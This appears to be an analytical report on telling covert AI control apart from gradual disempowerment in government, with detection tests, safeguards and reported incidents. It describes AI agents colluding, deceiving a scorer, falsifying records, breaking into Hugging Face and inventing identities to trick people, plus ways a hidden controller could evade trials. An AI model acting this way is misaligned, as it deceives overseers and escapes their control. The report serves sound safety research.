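Delegation caused more than the other 60 per cent. If the ministry had never let AI draft its budgets, the scheming AI could not have moved any money, and the share might have stayed at 10. Removing the hidden aim would undo 8 of the 20 points, while avoiding delegation would have undone all 20. These shares, 40 and 100 per cent, add up to 140 because the last 8 points needed both causes.

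For a single AI, the two scenarios differ almost in kind. Either the AI chooses what to tell the minister partly because of where that will lead the ministry, or it doesn't. The distinction can still blur, as Christiano saw, if a system has learned something between the measure its developers rewarded and a goal of its own. For a ministry or a whole government, the difference is one of degree. An AI's aims may explain the computing budget but nothing about schools, and may explain more of both next year. So finding a scheming AI in the ministry would not show that it had caused the minister's loss of authority. Investigators who traced that loss to ten years of ordinary purchases would still have to check whether an AI was now taking advantage of it.

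## What each scenario predicts, and what would distinguish them

Investigators at the finance ministry would first notice changes that both scenarios predict. Officials override the AI's recommendations less often and spend less time on each decision. The people who could do the work without the software have retired. Committees still vote, the ministry still publishes consultations, and the minister still signs the budget.

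Boudreaux at RAND suggests tracking several of these trends. They are good reasons to worry about the ministry, but they don't show whether anyone planned the change. Overrides become rare under covert AI control because the AI offers options it expects officials to accept, and under gradual disempowerment because officials have no other draft to turn to. They would also become rarer if the AI had got better at the job and officials could still reject its advice. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even increase people's effective control.

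### Where the predictions differ

A controlling AI cares about the result, so it has a reason to respond if a forecast fails to move money or a reformer threatens the arrangement. Under gradual disempowerment, many people have reasons to defend their own part of the system, but nobody looks after the overall outcome. The differences in the next table follow from this.

| What to check | Covert AI control | Gradual disempowerment | What could mislead investigators |
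|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in unrelated institutions | They favour one set of goals | They vary with local tools and incentives | Different models share many honest mistakes |
| Results after replacing the model | They move away from the hidden aim | They stay much the same | The new model shares the aim, or the old one had a harmless quirk |
| Resistance to reform | It changes with each attempt | It comes from open incentives and weakens when they change | Lobbyists adapt too |
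| Records | The AI falsifies those that would expose it | They are mostly accurate, but hardly anyone reads them | People commit fraud, and AI models invent facts by mistake |
| Humans who take back a decision | The AI obstructs them even if they do well | Competitors outperform them | Lost skills can look like sabotage |
| Early accidents | Clumsy bids for power, or none if the AI waits | Ordinary failures that people patch | Companies hide accidents |

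### Errors and replacements

A shared goal would be easiest to see in institutions that have little else in common. A finance ministry and a planning office might both underestimate the cost of data centres because they use the same outdated chip price. It would be stranger if the health service also overestimated the cost of new hospitals and the water regulator overestimated the supply in a valley proposed as a data centre site. These errors concern different facts, but they all make it more likely that more computing capacity will be built.

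Agreement between institutions is weak evidence by itself because, as Spiro notes, institutions that use the same model share its errors. Institutions that use different models can have nearly the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

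Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people independently and at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75^20) would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20 per cent got none. The simulation included no blacklist, although those applicants might suspect one.

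Investigators can learn more by checking whether the errors depend on who benefits. A flaw that makes a model underestimate revenue should do so whether the shortfall threatens hospitals or data centres. An AI deliberately favouring data centres would underestimate revenue only when the shortfall threatened hospitals. The ministry could test this by giving the system pairs of cases that differ only in which programme would lose money. This test compares the model with itself, so it avoids much of the difficulty that *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* identifies in deciding how much separate models should agree.

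Replacing the model is another way to test this. Under gradual disempowerment, the budget should stay much the same because the pressures on the ministry have not changed, while under covert control it should move away from the old model's aim. But ministries often replace software when other things, such as the government or the economy, are also changing, so a single replacement proves little.

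### Reform, records and taking decisions back

Suppose parliament orders the ministry to have a human economist check every forecast. Under gradual disempowerment, officials would openly complain about delays, and suppliers would openly warn that other countries will get ahead. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to have strong incentives to get around limits on AI. But much of this opposition should fade if parliament pays for the economists and gives the ministry two more months. Under covert control, the AI would use complaints about cost or delay only as a way to avoid the checks. Once parliament had dealt with those complaints, the AI might find a legal difficulty, or schedule the checks for weeks when the economists are on leave.

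Resistance that adapts in this way suggests that someone is directing it, but a software supplier with good lobbyists could be doing so. Some of the resistance could also arise without direction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which people who profit from AI adopt beliefs that justify their behaviour and choose AI systems that play down the danger, and companies supply such systems to meet the demand. A ministry's AI might argue against every reform because reassuring products sell well. But this demand would not explain why the data for the economists' checks kept arriving late.

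Records could also help distinguish the two scenarios. In the gradual case, there may be millions of pages, but anyone who reads the right ones will find out what happened. In the covert case, reading more carefully may not help, because the false records will probably agree with one another. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes how an AI that wants to avoid oversight might manipulate the feedback its overseers use to monitor it. Investigators therefore have to compare the records with something the AI cannot edit, such as the number of servers in a building.

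Checking a random sample of the ministry's files could be enough to find a false one. If 1 per cent were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. But one false file would not be enough to show a plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others". False figures that all hid the same spending would meet that definition, but a few invented figures scattered across unrelated files hardly would.

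Even systematic deception does not establish that one AI controls the institutions. In Christiano's story of factories and auditors, many systems falsify results, each to deceive its own inspectors. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that an AI which cares only about its reward on a task has no reason to keep covering its tracks once it has the reward, and would not try to stop people from improving their oversight. A single faked report is therefore weaker evidence of a long-term aim than false records that are kept up to date for years and extended whenever auditors add a new check.

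People who take a decision back from AI can fail in either scenario. Suppose a town council starts to handle planning applications itself. Under gradual disempowerment, it might give up without anyone obstructing it, because it needs six weeks for each application, neighbouring towns that use AI need a day, and developers go elsewhere. Under covert control, it might fail for reasons that faster work would not fix. Developers put up with the delay, but the maps the council receives contain errors whenever it is about to refuse a data centre, and a regional office that still uses AI starts to claim those applications.

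### Whether early accidents give warning

Small disasters could alert people before they lost control. Clarke and Martin argue that some are likely because companies want to deploy AI as soon as it is profitable, so some systems with bad goals would go into use before they could foresee that causing an accident would get them shut down. If systems have learned a goal unrelated to the one that training rewarded, and seek influence to achieve it, Clarke and Martin expect the accidents to be more violent than the collusion between factories and auditors.

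One of the two added in a comment that there might be hardly any warnings if AI systems learned to plan over long periods before they learned good goals. The factory's AI and the auditor's AI would both realise that people would probably catch them eventually, so they would behave well until they were much stronger. Repairs could also reduce the warnings. If people corrected all the misbehaviour they could see without solving the underlying problem, they might train systems to avoid getting caught. A quiet period after many repairs could mean either that the repairs had worked or that they had taught the systems to hide their misbehaviour.

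Gradual disempowerment could also happen without many visible disasters. Clarke and Martin point this out about the first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, in which AI systems keep pursuing goals close enough to what people want that the world still looks good. They think people in this story would keep delegating to AI even without exceptionally strong competition, because few accidents give them a reason to stop. The Production Web story needs much stronger competition because the danger is more obvious.

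The kind of accident is more informative than the number of accidents. A power cut caused by faulty forecasting software fits either scenario. If the software had also deleted the logs that showed its mistake, that would be evidence for covert control, and the evidence would be stronger if later versions did the same thing more skilfully.

### How much one sign should change the odds

Investigators can combine such evidence with their earlier judgement by using Bayes' rule:

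new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under covert control / chance of the evidence under gradual disempowerment)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose the investigators start with odds of 1 to 9 for covert control, or 10 per cent, and consider only these two explanations. They look for revenue errors that depend on who benefits. A competent hidden controller would leave this sign 10 per cent of the time, and the undirected process would produce it by chance 1 per cent of the time. The sign is thus ten times likelier under covert control, and finding it changes the odds to

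(1/9) × 10 = 10/9

which is a probability of about 53 per cent. If they find nothing, the new odds are

(1/9) × (0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.101

which is about 9.2 per cent. Finding the sign would make covert control slightly more likely than not, while finding nothing would barely change the investigators' minds, because a competent controller usually leaves no sign anyway.

Repeating the search helps only if each attempt has a separate chance of success. Ten independent searches that found nothing would lower the probability to about 4 per cent. But an AI that can evade one search can probably evade similar ones, so nine more may add little to the first. The same limitation applies to positive results. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise the probability from 53 per cent to about 92 per cent, but two ministries that use the same software might show the same sign for the same innocent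 reason.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) notes that existing studies do not establish which combination of warning signs would show that an AI was approaching loss of control rather than failing particular tests. It proposes 13 indicators, grouped under three factors drawn from research on harmful human behaviour. For a ministry, the most useful combination would be signs unlikely to share an innocent cause, such as deleted logs together with errors that favour one programme.

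The 53 per cent also leaves out the possibility that the AI is secretly loyal to a person. Suppose the investigators had given that explanation 10 per cent as well, leaving 80 per cent for gradual disempowerment, and that a secretly loyal AI would leave the sign just as often. After finding the sign, they should put covert AI control and secret loyalty at about 36 per cent each. They would have good reason to suspect deliberate control, but the sign wouldn't help them tell whether an AI or a person was behind it.

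### A hidden controller that imitates drift

A sufficiently capable AI could defeat all these checks by making its control look like gradual disempowerment. It could include some errors in its forecasts that worked against its own aim, lose a few arguments over reform, and let competition push people out wherever that suited it. If the imitation were perfect, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the investigators' estimate would stay at 10 per cent however long they watched.

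Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people may be unable to detect the most severe incidents after deployment or trace them to a cause. Researchers may also be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically without creating the danger they want to study. Uuk and colleagues treat this as a limit on the evidence researchers can obtain, not as a sign that AI lacks the abilities.

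The objection is very strong against investigators who only observe. But even an AI that imitates gradual disempowerment has to change some results to control the ministry, and it can hide the change only as long as nobody knows what the results would have been without it. An experiment can show what they would have been.

Suppose 100 regional finance offices use the same AI, and the government draws lots to choose 50 that will switch to other products. With ordinary software, the offices would spend an average of 22 per cent of their budgets on computing. With the scheming AI, they spend 30. If individual offices vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

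10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2 points

The gap of 8 points is four standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 trials. The AI could hide by reducing its effect to 2 points, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, but it would give up three quarters of its influence over spending. The government could detect the smaller effect as clearly as the larger one if it had 1,600 offices to test.

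The AI could try to defeat the trial. If it knew about the trial, it might behave honestly in the 50 offices that kept using AI. Their computing budgets would then fall when the trial began, even though those offices had changed nothing, and the drop would be visible in comparison with earlier years' records. The AI might avoid this drop by behaving honestly well before the trial, but if trials could begin at any time, it would always have to behave honestly.

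The replacements might share the old AI's aim, so the government should use several suppliers and give some offices a simple statistical model that cannot plan. Offices that exchange data should switch together, since the old AI could otherwise influence the new systems through the figures it sends them. People should use dice to assign offices to groups and analyse the results on separate computers. A difference between the groups could still come from a harmless quirk in the old product, which the paired cases could help to rule out.

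A negative result from a trial of this kind is stronger evidence against covert control than one from the ordinary search. If the trial would detect covert control 60 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, finding nothing would lower the probability of covert control from 10 to about 4.5 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent after the ordinary search. An AI that could corrupt the lottery, the replacements and the statisticians would still escape detection, but it would probably be close to no longer needing a finance ministry, and so would have less reason to hide.

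The government could also return decisions to humans in, say, 20 randomly chosen offices, staffing them with economists for two years and giving half of them extra money to make up for slower work. Under gradual disempowerment, the offices with extra money should cope better than those without it, and mistakes from lost skills should affect decisions about roads as much as decisions about computing. Under covert control, the money would help less, and problems would follow decisions that threatened the AI's aim. For example, an office might get its data late after cutting its computing budget, but not after cutting its road budget.

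Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. A commenter on *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism* argues that the only way to tell whether an organisation can do something is to try it, and that finding a problem after a critical threshold does not help. The trial with 20 offices would also need to happen early enough. If the government waited until it could no longer find economists to staff the offices, human decision-making would fail under either scenario, so the result would not help to distinguish between the two.

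## What tests, incidents and usage data show so far

Most of the evidence on the two scenarios comes from outside government. Researchers have tested AI systems for deception, two security incidents in July 2026 showed how such systems behave when little stops them, and several studies describe how people use AI at home and at work. None of this evidence concerns an institution that has lost its authority in either way, but it helps show which conditions for each scenario already exist. Covert AI control requires an AI that can deceive people, cooperate with its copies, persuade officials and pursue a goal that outlasts its current task. Gradual disempowerment requires people to keep delegating decisions and to lose the ability to take them back.

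### Deception in tests

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for scheming, counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 model took such actions 13 per cent of the time. After the researchers trained it to reason about rules against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent.

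The real improvement may be smaller. The models' reasoning often included statements that they were probably being tested, and they behaved better in those cases. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. A measured misbehaviour rate of 0.4 per cent would then mean a rate of 4 per cent in the tests it did not recognise.

A covert action also does not show that a model plans to take control of an institution such as a ministry. A model might deliberately do badly on a test after reading that a high score would prevent its release. It could deceive the testers in this way without having a goal that extends beyond the conversation. To show a long-term goal, researchers would have to find the same hidden aim in many unrelated tasks, preferably over months.

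### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the critic of gradual disempowerment. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

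OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises can't be solved that way. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but some of those with impossible exercises found a way to leave messages for others. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

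The agents tried to pass by deceiving the automatic scorer. They soon worked out how to produce the right flags, but expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. So they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have got full marks by handing them in.

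Covert control of many institutions would need this kind of cooperation. While it was active, one agent gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts of the work. It had taken over the project from an agent with less computing budget left, which sent it a file of notes. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to run experiments whose results only the others could use. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, but after other agents pressured it, it concluded that the sacrifice was rational.

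One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. A commenter on the post proposed a simpler reading, in which the system tries very hard to complete its task and communicates, hides information and influences the evaluator because doing so is useful for the task. The motives METR found mostly support this reading. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 aimed to get access to the scorer or information about it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. It explains less well why some agents lowered their own chances for the sake of others. But an OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this without any hidden goal.

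Sixty-six of the 100 also sought shared infrastructure or login details, which are useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom and Carlsmith would expect an AI with ambitious goals to collect such things. But these agents collected them to improve a test score within days, and most of the reasoning METR quotes is about passing the exercises or helping other agents pass theirs.

The cooperation was also brief and often clumsy. Agents raised false alarms and apologised for them, and confidently predicted system restarts that did not happen. This falls far short of steering budgets for ten years, although no single agent would need to last that long if the project passed from one agent to the next.

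An earlier episode shows how easily investigators could see a hidden planner where there is none. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the system through which agents had been leaving messages, which erased an earlier message board. Two days later, new agents were exchanging messages. They apparently rediscovered the idea because they had similar tasks and the same opportunity, but an investigator could easily have suspected that something had adapted to the repair.

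### What the agents hid, and from whom

At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's records showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own work, and about 7 per cent did so in small trials. They were trying to deceive the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid detection by people, such as an innocent description attached to malicious material. The agents also wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read, which an AI competent at covert control would avoid.

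Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few raised ethical objections, but METR found none that alerted a human and only three to six that considered it. If the 1,200 agents had been independent, the absence of any report would put each one's chance of reporting below about 0.25 per cent, using the usual upper limit of 3/*n* for something that never happened in *n* attempts. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model, so the lack of reports is closer to one observation than to 1,200. It is still evidence that a ministry can't count on one copy of a model to report another.

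These findings depend on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that took part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had missed deception or played it down. The investigators also did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigations of such incidents should cover both questions, but acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The answers would be better evidence about long-term goals than the attack itself.

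### Agents that tried to deceive a stranger

Less than two weeks after the attack, agents did try to deceive people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was running hacking challenges from 25 to 28 July when agents began to act against real people and organisations on the internet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a person into accepting it, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no harm.

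Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 per cent. That range applies only to these two challenges under these conditions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gives models open internet access and switches off some safety filters to find out what they can do. AISI had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, which the law firm Pinsent Masons lists as a possible cause.

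Nobody had told these agents to deceive anyone, and AISI had not expected behaviour this serious, though a ministry would give its budget software stricter instructions than these agents had. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes the institute describing "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". The Hugging Face agents mostly tried to fool machines, so the invented identities are better evidence that an AI will deceive a person when that helps with a task.

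The task was still a puzzle that would be over in hours or days, and the agents did not stay hidden for long. AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the tests. Covert control would require an AI to avoid leaving such traces for years. An AI that influenced a ministry only through the drafts it was supposed to write would leave fewer traces, because it would not need to send data anywhere unusual.

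### Persuading people who can say no

An AI that governs covertly also has to persuade officials. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. The next table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved the ratings, compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how many more points AI moved them.

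| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The last row covers 43 debaters who returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity, so its influence extends beyond ratings.

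Much of the AI's lead came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Earlier experiments are consistent with this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a 2026 paper that reviews them, reports that rich factual content mattered more than tailoring messages to the reader, although the findings on tailoring conflict.

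This kind of persuasion would suit a ministry, where people expect long, factual documents. An AI that selected facts to favour data centres would look to a minister like a well-prepared adviser. Knowing the subject might not protect her much, since the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and still 5.4 among those who knew more. But the participants were alone with one persuader and had little at stake. A minister can ask a colleague who disagrees, and she may have to defend the decision in parliament.

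The researchers told the AI in each conversation what to argue for. The experiments therefore show that AI has the persuasive ability covert control would need, at least in text, but they do not show whether an AI would use that ability for an aim of its own.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

The relevant evidence on gradual disempowerment is about what people choose to delegate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic, and another, Raymond Douglas, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

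The study defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations and rated each one's potential to lead to this, from "none" to "severe". A conversation would count as severe if, for example, the assistant confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user let the assistant make decisions in many parts of life.

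The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048 per cent, or about 720 conversations in the sample. Signs that users had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude wrote and regretting it, appeared in 0.018 per cent, or about 270. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgment that was not their own.

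Small errors can distort rates this low. If the rating model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so being one level off can turn moderate into severe. The ratings also miss some cases, because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never go back and say so. Sharma and colleagues do not claim precision, and they think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

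Users' approval of these conversations may matter more than how rare they are. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of positive ratings than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs also tended to be pleased. Those who had acted against their values were much less pleased, presumably because they had noticed. If a company trained its assistant only to earn good ratings, the assistant could end up encouraging people to defer to it, even if nobody wanted that.

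Anthropic's own training did not clearly encourage disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers, and used one of the company's preference models, which score possible answers during training, to choose among Claude's replies. Choosing the highest-scoring replies made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the increase came from changes in Claude, in its users, or in the kinds of conversations people rated.

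None of this measures effective authority. By the study's definition, a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values within it. So can a minister who signs the AI's draft budget because he knows that rejecting it would leave the state without one. A man who lets Claude write to his ex-partner and regrets it counts as disempowered, although no institution has changed. Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment, although the economists' loss of skills is central to what happens at the finance ministry.

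Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rates, with about 8 per cent carrying a moderate or severe risk. The figure was below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. This low rate suggests little risk to programmers' beliefs and values, but it does not measure whether their employers could still manage without Claude.

Sharma and colleagues suggest how the two kinds of disempowerment might connect. Teams of people and AI could outperform people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected their human members' values, and such teams would then do more and more of the important work. The data show that some people do hand over decisions to AI in this way, but not that those people outcompete others.

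### Delegation at work and in parliament

Workplace studies give more direct evidence about institutions. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (October 2026) describes how a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. In the uses of AI that the group examined, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. The group found no consistent change in the skills the work required.

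A study of these supervisors' duties cannot show whether they are able to reject the AI's proposals in practice. Their job titles and hours would be the same even if they had to accept the proposals because they had no other way to get the work done.

The finding on skills is slight evidence against the idea that delegation quickly makes people unable to do the work themselves, though the skills a job requires may differ from the skills its holder keeps. EconoTimes also describes an August 2026 paper in which Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people pay less attention when an AI keeps asking for their approval, and that long reliance on automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. If they are right, the move into supervision that the MIT group observed could weaken human control over time, but they did not measure whether this is happening at those companies.

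There is less evidence about governments. Sharma and colleagues, citing another writer, mention that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches. An MP who does this has delegated the wording but may still have chosen the argument, and her party probably influences her vote more than the software does. This would be more serious if AI also decided which bills she read and what she thought was wrong with them.

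METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a well-documented example of people delegating work to AI under time pressure. The three investigators had six days to examine about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was investigating. The investigators write that a similar investigation in that time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

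They kept their authority. They changed their instructions when the results were poor, checked samples by hand, and told readers which findings they trusted less. But they could check only a small part of the work, and they had to choose between relying on AI and knowing much less about the attack. An official with a deadline and 10,000 pages of bids would face the same choice, perhaps without the time or expertise to look for mistakes.

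### Ingredients that are still missing

Covert AI control requires all five of its premises to hold for the same AI, but the evidence for them comes from different systems and settings. The Hugging Face agents cooperated on a large scale but rarely tried to fool people. Agents in AISI's tests tried to fool people and failed. The AI in the persuasion experiments did persuade people, but with arguments that researchers had asked for. Researchers found no AI in these cases with a goal that outlasted its task, or one that preferred ruling through an institution to obeying it.

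Failing to find a goal of covert control in tests is only weak evidence that none exists. The incidents are slightly stronger evidence, since many of the agents involved wrote that their goal was to pass. However, these agents were probably not the kind of patient system that covert control requires.

Evidence that people delegate to AI and are willing to defer to it is relatively easy to find. Researchers have not yet shown that an organisation can no longer reject what its AI proposes, or that any organisation treats people worse because it needs them less. This evidence could be missing even if no AI is hiding anything, because studies have mostly measured how much people use AI. Few have asked how often people reject its proposals, or what they do instead.

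## Which safeguards work against which scenario

Governments have to choose safeguards without knowing whether either scenario has begun. Each scenario depends on several conditions, and a safeguard works by removing at least one of them. Covert AI control requires an AI system to have a hidden aim and wide reach, and to stay undetected. Gradual disempowerment requires organisations to keep delegating work to AI until people can no longer take it back. A safeguard against one scenario may have no effect on the other, or may make it worse.

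### Removing or exposing a hidden aim

Alignment researchers try to ensure that an AI has no hidden aim. If developers succeeded at this, the finance ministry's software would have no reason to skew its forecasts. But they would struggle to tell whether they had succeeded, because a scheming AI could behave as well in tests as an aligned one.

Researchers can also use interpretability methods, which try to match patterns in a model's internal calculations with concepts, such as a particular goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. However,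 the researchers had planted the goal partly through documents in the training data, which the successful teams could search, and a goal that a model acquired by accident might not leave such evidence.

Outside auditors would need similar access. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the study that describes secretly loyal AI, recommends showing them the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its change history. They would also need time. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI. An evaluator who worked inside the company all year could follow a model through training and question staff while they still remembered their decisions, but she would depend on the company for access and might come to see problems the way her colleagues did.

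Secure development makes it harder to deliberately give a model a hidden aim. Forethought suggests dividing the work among separate teams, having several people review all the code, and recording a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that anyone can check later for changes. Senior executives should face the same restrictions, since they could most easily order staff to build in a secret loyalty. The restrictions would also hinder an AI that tried to tamper with its successor, as Agent-4 does in AI 2027, but they do little about an aim that emerges from ordinary training. If the model was already scheming when the company finished training it, the fingerprint would only confirm that the ministry was using that same model.

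A government can limit the damage from an AI with a hidden aim by buying AI for critical offices from several independent suppliers. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes that public bodies run several models on identical inputs, compare the answers, and stay able to change supplier without redesigning their work. If a scheming AI in the finance ministry skewed its forecasts, officials could then notice that they differed from another model's. The protection is weaker if the models share blind spots or collude.

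None of this would have helped the minister whose ministry drifted, since none of its tools had a hidden aim.

### Keeping people in the decision

Kulveit and colleagues propose several safeguards against gradual disempowerment but write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They want governments to measure human influence, for example by tracking how much income goes to people and how large a part people play in making laws. Such figures would help officials notice the change but would not give anyone a reason to stop delegating to AI, and organisations could improve the figures without giving people more power.

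Another proposal is to tax income from AI and use the money to support human participation, which would weaken the pressure to replace people. The cost depends on how cheap the AI is. If a clerk costs $20 an hour and an AI does the same work for 20 cents, the state would have to pay $19.80 of the clerk's hourly wage to make the two equally cheap for an employer. A government could afford this for judges, auditors and budget economists, but not for a whole economy.

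Kulveit and colleagues also suggest strengthening people's influence directly, through faster democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent individual citizens. A citizen's delegate could read a 4,000-page bill overnight and tell her which clauses would cost her money. This could help people keep up with institutions that already use AI. But using a delegate still means handing work over to AI, and if every citizen's delegate ran on the same model, a hidden aim in that model could influence both the government and its critics.

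RAND's proposals focus on who decides. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions where the stakes are high, such as in democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. The effect of such a rule depends on its wording. Suppose a committee has two human members and three AIs that always vote alike, and a new rule requires at least one human vote to pass any decision. The two humans can now block anything if they vote together, but they still cannot pass anything without an AI's vote, much like the minister who may reject a budget but cannot get another one. A rule that required a human majority on the committee would let people adopt decisions as well as block them.

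Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to track the human share of these coalitions over time, because each change may not look alarming on its own. RAND researchers are developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. If these audits work, they could fill a gap in current testing, which mostly measures what a model can do.

### Safeguards that help in both cases

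Slower AI development would delay both scenarios. It would give researchers more time to learn how to detect hidden aims, and parliaments and schools more time to adapt. But a pause in training new models would not stop ministries from buying existing ones, and the ministry in the gradual scenario needed only software that beat its own economists. A country that paused alone might also fall behind its rivals. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people can keep meaningful agency only if a global security architecture keeps relations among competitors stable enough. On that view, a lasting slowdown would depend on an international agreement.

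Limits on delegation can take effect in a single ministry. Stix and colleagues recommend asking where an AI will work, what resources it can use and what it has permission to do, and then granting only what the task needs. For example, the budget system could be allowed to read revenue figures but not edit them, and have no direct contact with the central bank's AI. This would limit what a scheming AI could do and leave some steps to people. However, an AI needs very few permissions to steer a minister through its advice.

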